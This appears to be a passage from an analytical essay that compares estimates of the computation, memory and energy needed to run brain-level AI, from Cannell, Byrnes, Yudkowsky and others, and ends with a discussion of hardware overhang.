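Reading all the weights at regular intervals takes a lot of energy. Cannell calculates that moving 10¹⁵ bits over the 3 centimetres between a GPU and its memory takes about 3,000 joules. Doing this 100 times per second would take 300 kilowatts, or 300 watts per copy when divided among 1,000 copies, while the brain runs on about 20 watts. The brain stores each synapse's strength in the synapse itself, so only the neurons' signals have to travel, and there are about 10,000 times fewer neurons than connections.

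AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) compares the cost of hardware with the pay of a person who earns about $100 per hour, which gives a way to judge whether such a machine would be affordable. If renting one of the assumed chips cost $4 per hour, $100 would rent 25 chips for an hour. One simulated brain on 521 chips would cost about $2,080 per hour, or 21 times what the person earns. If the same machine ran 42 copies, each would cost about $50 per hour.

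### How much less than a brain might be enough

All of these figures assume that the program needs as many operations or synapses as the brain. Some people think better software could do the brain's tasks with far fewer. Closing the software optimisation gap wouldn't reduce the FLOP/s needed, because Carlsmith's estimate already assumes a computer that is never idle. Better implementation can bring a real machine closer to 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, but only a different algorithm could do the same tasks with fewer operations.

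| Position | FLOP/s, or simpler operations per second | Compared with 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Cannell: brain as a dense network on a GPU | 10¹⁷ | 100 times more |
| Byrnes: upper bound | 10¹⁴ | 10 times less |
| Byrnes: brain's algorithms written directly for a chip | 10¹¹ to 10¹² | 1,000 to 10,000 times less |
| Yudkowsky: home computer from 1995 | about 10⁸ | 10 million times less |
| Yudkowsky: Intel 286 processor from 1982 | about 2 × 10⁶ | 500 million times less |

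In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a gaming computer with one RTX 4090 graphics card could run, at human speed, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes that programmers have already had about three years to improve a working method.

Byrnes treats the brain's computation as an upper bound. He starts from Carlsmith's count but chooses lower values, with 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes reaching synapses per second and one operation for each. He expects a further reduction, perhaps 100-fold, from writing the brain's learning algorithms directly for a chip instead of simulating the neurons that carry them out. He admits he gives no justification for the factor of 100.

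One of his examples shows that a factor of this size can occur. A programmer who wanted to reproduce the Super Nintendo games console exactly needed a computer running at 3 GHz, about 1,000 times the console's clock speed. Less exact programs had run the same games on 25 MHz computers in the 1990s, often with corrections for individual games. The exact version needed about 120 times the clock speed of those computers. But those programmers understood the console better than anyone understands the brain's algorithms.

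The RTX 4090 performs at most 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so a program that needed the full 10¹⁴ would take three cards at 40% utilisation and 110 at 1.1%. If the 100-fold saving is real, one card would be roughly enough even at 1.1%. Byrnes's conclusion therefore depends much more on an algorithm that nobody has found than on well-written code. He is "quite confident" that AGI of this kind needs important new ideas.

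Byrnes also estimates that the brain stores at most about 10 GB, or 0.001 bits per synapse. He guesses that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, could be compressed to 100 GB and still contain 100 times as much knowledge about language, celebrities, insects and so on as a person has. The person's knowledge of these subjects would then take up about 1 GB. He thinks it occupies about a tenth of the cortex, which gives 10 GB in total. As a check, somebody who permanently stored 100 bits per second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 GB.

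In 2024, Byrnes raised the limit to 100 GB after a reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He did not change his overall conclusion, but an RTX 4090 has only 24 GB of memory, so 100 GB would take five cards or some way of keeping most of the information elsewhere. It would still fit on one of the assumed data-centre chips, whereas the brain's synapses would need 521.

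Cannell disputes this in the comments. He accepts that the brain's information content may be far smaller than its number of synapses, but argues that compact storage makes a network slower to use. For example, a compressed model of a three-dimensional scene must use all its parameters to calculate a single point, while a larger, sparser structure can look the point up quickly. If this holds for the brain, a program that saved memory by compressing its knowledge would need more arithmetic.

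Byrnes replies with a rough comparison. Running GPT-3 forwards and backwards once takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If the whole cortex performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a tenth of it would use 3 × 10¹² FLOP in 0.3 seconds, the time he allows for a thought. The compact model would then need a tenth as much computation as the brain. This comparison holds only if one pass through GPT-3 accomplishes about as much as a human thought, which is hard to test.

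Current language models support part of Byrnes's case. GLM-5, the 744-billion-parameter model in SemiAnalysis's tests, takes up about 370 GB with 4-bit weights, so it needs two of the assumed chips. A program can therefore store more facts than any person knows in less than 1% of 100 TB. This doesn't show how much memory a program needs to keep learning from experience as people do.

Cannell also objects that the RTX 4090 reaches its advertised speed only with dense matrices. He estimates that at least nine out of ten possible local connections in the cortex don't exist. Representing 10¹⁴ synapses as dense matrices would therefore take 10¹⁵ entries, and using them 100 times per second would take about 10¹⁷ operations per second. Even 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 100 cards, because simulating a single brain means multiplying matrices by vectors, and each operation then requires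 reading about one byte from memory. Storing 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each would take over 4,000 cards. These objections concern implementation and hardware, and they are consistent with the low utilisation of single-user language models and brain simulations.

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks far less hardware could be enough. Byrnes quotes his remark that a superintelligence could "probably" run a human-level mind at human speed on a 286, a computer from the 1980s. He also wouldn't be surprised if people eventually managed it on a 1995 home computer, though he thinks getting close might take them a hundred or a thousand years.

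A 286 running at 12.5 MHz needs seven clock cycles for an addition, so it can perform about 1.8 million per second. One objection is that the machine couldn't even process video. Suppose a program performs nine multiplications and nine additions for each pixel of a small 320 by 240 image. At 13 cycles per multiplication, one image takes 1.1 seconds, too slow to catch a ball.

Faster code for the same calculation wouldn't help much, but a different method might. If the program first processed one pixel in 16, that pass would take only 0.07 seconds, and the program could then process just the area around the ball. The objection therefore rules out only one way of doing the task. Memory is a more serious problem. A 286 can address only 16 million bytes, and Byrnes doubts that this can hold enough knowledge for human-level abilities. His original estimate of 10 GB is over 600 times larger.

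In a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021), Yudkowsky argues that biology is a poor guide to how much computation AGI needs. He compares this to energy use, where people who know how brains and computers consume power can see that the two amounts have little to do with each other. He says he has specific ideas for building AGI other than scaling up neural networks, but he doesn't explain them because he thinks publishing a correct theory would do harm. Nobody else can therefore check whether his algorithms would reduce the computation needed by a factor of ten million or not at all.

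Chess is some evidence for large savings, since Stockfish could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop processor. Byrnes also quotes Paul Christiano's remark that superhuman chess takes much less than an insect's brain. Byrnes finds this plausible because a honey bee has about a billion synapses, while a strong chess network probably has fewer than 50 million parameters. But Christiano also thinks science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, though he says it is unclear how much better.

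Cannell mainly argues that the brain's energy use per operation is within about a factor of ten of the physical minimum for a computer of its size and type. If so, hardware that matches the brain's efficiency will have little room to improve, and AI could not suddenly become a million times more efficient.

DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputes Cannell's physics. Erasing a bit at room temperature releases at least about 0.02 electronvolts (a very small unit of energy) as heat. Cannell assumes up to 1 electronvolt, to keep errors rare, but a computer could in principle recover most of that. Cannell also assumes about 6,000 electronvolts for one 8-bit multiplication, because the brain represents numbers by amounts of charge, but the theoretical minimum for a digital multiplication is below 0.32 electronvolts. Moving a bit without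 erasing it has no minimum energy requirement.

Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, which lose this energy as heat. His limit is one of engineering, but it may hold for a long time because no practical computer recovers the energy. Others doubt that the brain is even close to the physical minimum. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel calls this "very unlikely" and mentions that biological systems sometimes use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

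A limit on the energy per operation would not show how many operations a task needs. A pocket calculator could use each operation with perfect efficiency and still waste energy by adding 7 to itself 1,000 times instead of multiplying. Cannell's essay leaves out the efficiency of the methods people learn. In the discussion with DaemonicSigil, Cannell calls his argument about software "softer and less quantitative". He bases it on his early prediction that larger neural networks would succeed, and he expects some room for improvement, but not much.

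Cannell's argument about moving data is much stronger. By his figures, moving the weights of a single brain-sized network takes about 15,000 times the brain's power. Sharing the weights among 1,000 copies would reduce this to about 15 times the brain's power per copy, and reading only the synapses that receive spikes could also save energy. He thinks matching the brain's efficiency will probably require chips that are more like the brain, with data stored next to the arithmetic units.

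Energy use may still not determine whether people build such a machine. Byrnes points out that at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a computer that used 1,000 times as much power as a brain would cost only about $2 per hour. At that price, Cannell's 300 kilowatts would cost $30 per hour.

### How large is the hardware overhang?

A hardware overhang is a situation in which existing hardware could do much more than current software gets from it. If somebody then finds much better software, they can use it at once on chips that other people have already bought. Its size can be written as

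hardware overhang = possible implementation gain × possible algorithmic gain

The first factor is limited because utilisation can't exceed 100%. Suppose a company's chips can run 100,000 copies of an AI system at 40% utilisation. With perfect code, the same chips could run at most 250,000. If utilisation started at 21%, the limit would be 476,000. In practice, the gain would be smaller. The measured gaps therefore support an overhang of about 2 to 5 times for large AI systems, with the upper end most likely soon after a new model or chip comes out.

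The evidence for brain simulations is weaker. Better communication made CerebroSim 1.6 to 3.6 times faster, and CoreNEURON's new data layout gave speedups of 2 to 7 times. Gains in several parts of a simulator could combine to more than this, but they would not make the machine much smaller if its size depended on the memory needed to store the synapses. Reducing memory use would then matter more, and CoreNEURON reduced it by a factor of 4 to 7.

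A much larger overhang would have to come from the second factor. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether AI systems could improve their own software in a runaway loop without better chips. Implementation gains could help start such a loop, but they can speed up a system that begins at 40% utilisation by at most a factor of 2.5. Further progress on the same hardware would need better algorithms or training.

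Cannell expects these to become harder to find as well. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), he argues that young engineering fields start far from the best possible designs and can improve quickly, while mature ones must give up one advantage to gain another. Attention kernels fit this pattern. Whether AI algorithms are already mature is much less clear, since the number of operations needed for a given performance has kept falling.

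The size of the overhang affects an argument about how fast to develop AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in 2023 that reaching AGI sooner could make the transition slower and easier to coordinate, because there would be less spare computing power in the world. Byrnes replies that if one gaming card is enough, the overhang is already enormous and hurrying would not prevent it. About 130,000 RTX 4090s had apparently been sold by early 2023, mostly to individuals. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) discusses a related scenario in which a small team builds superintelligence with very little hardware. His reply and this scenario both depend on an algorithm that has not been discovered. If AGI instead needs hundreds of data-centre chips for each copy, few individuals could run it.

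By Cannell's figures, the number of different brain-sized networks that GPUs could run depends heavily on memory, even with a fixed brain estimate. He calculates that the GPUs NVIDIA produced in 2021 could perform 5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, enough for five million brains at 10¹⁵ each. But if a brain-sized network fills 1,000 GPUs, and each GPU can do roughly one brain's arithmetic, the same chips could hold only about 5,000 networks with different memories, each running as 1,000 copies.
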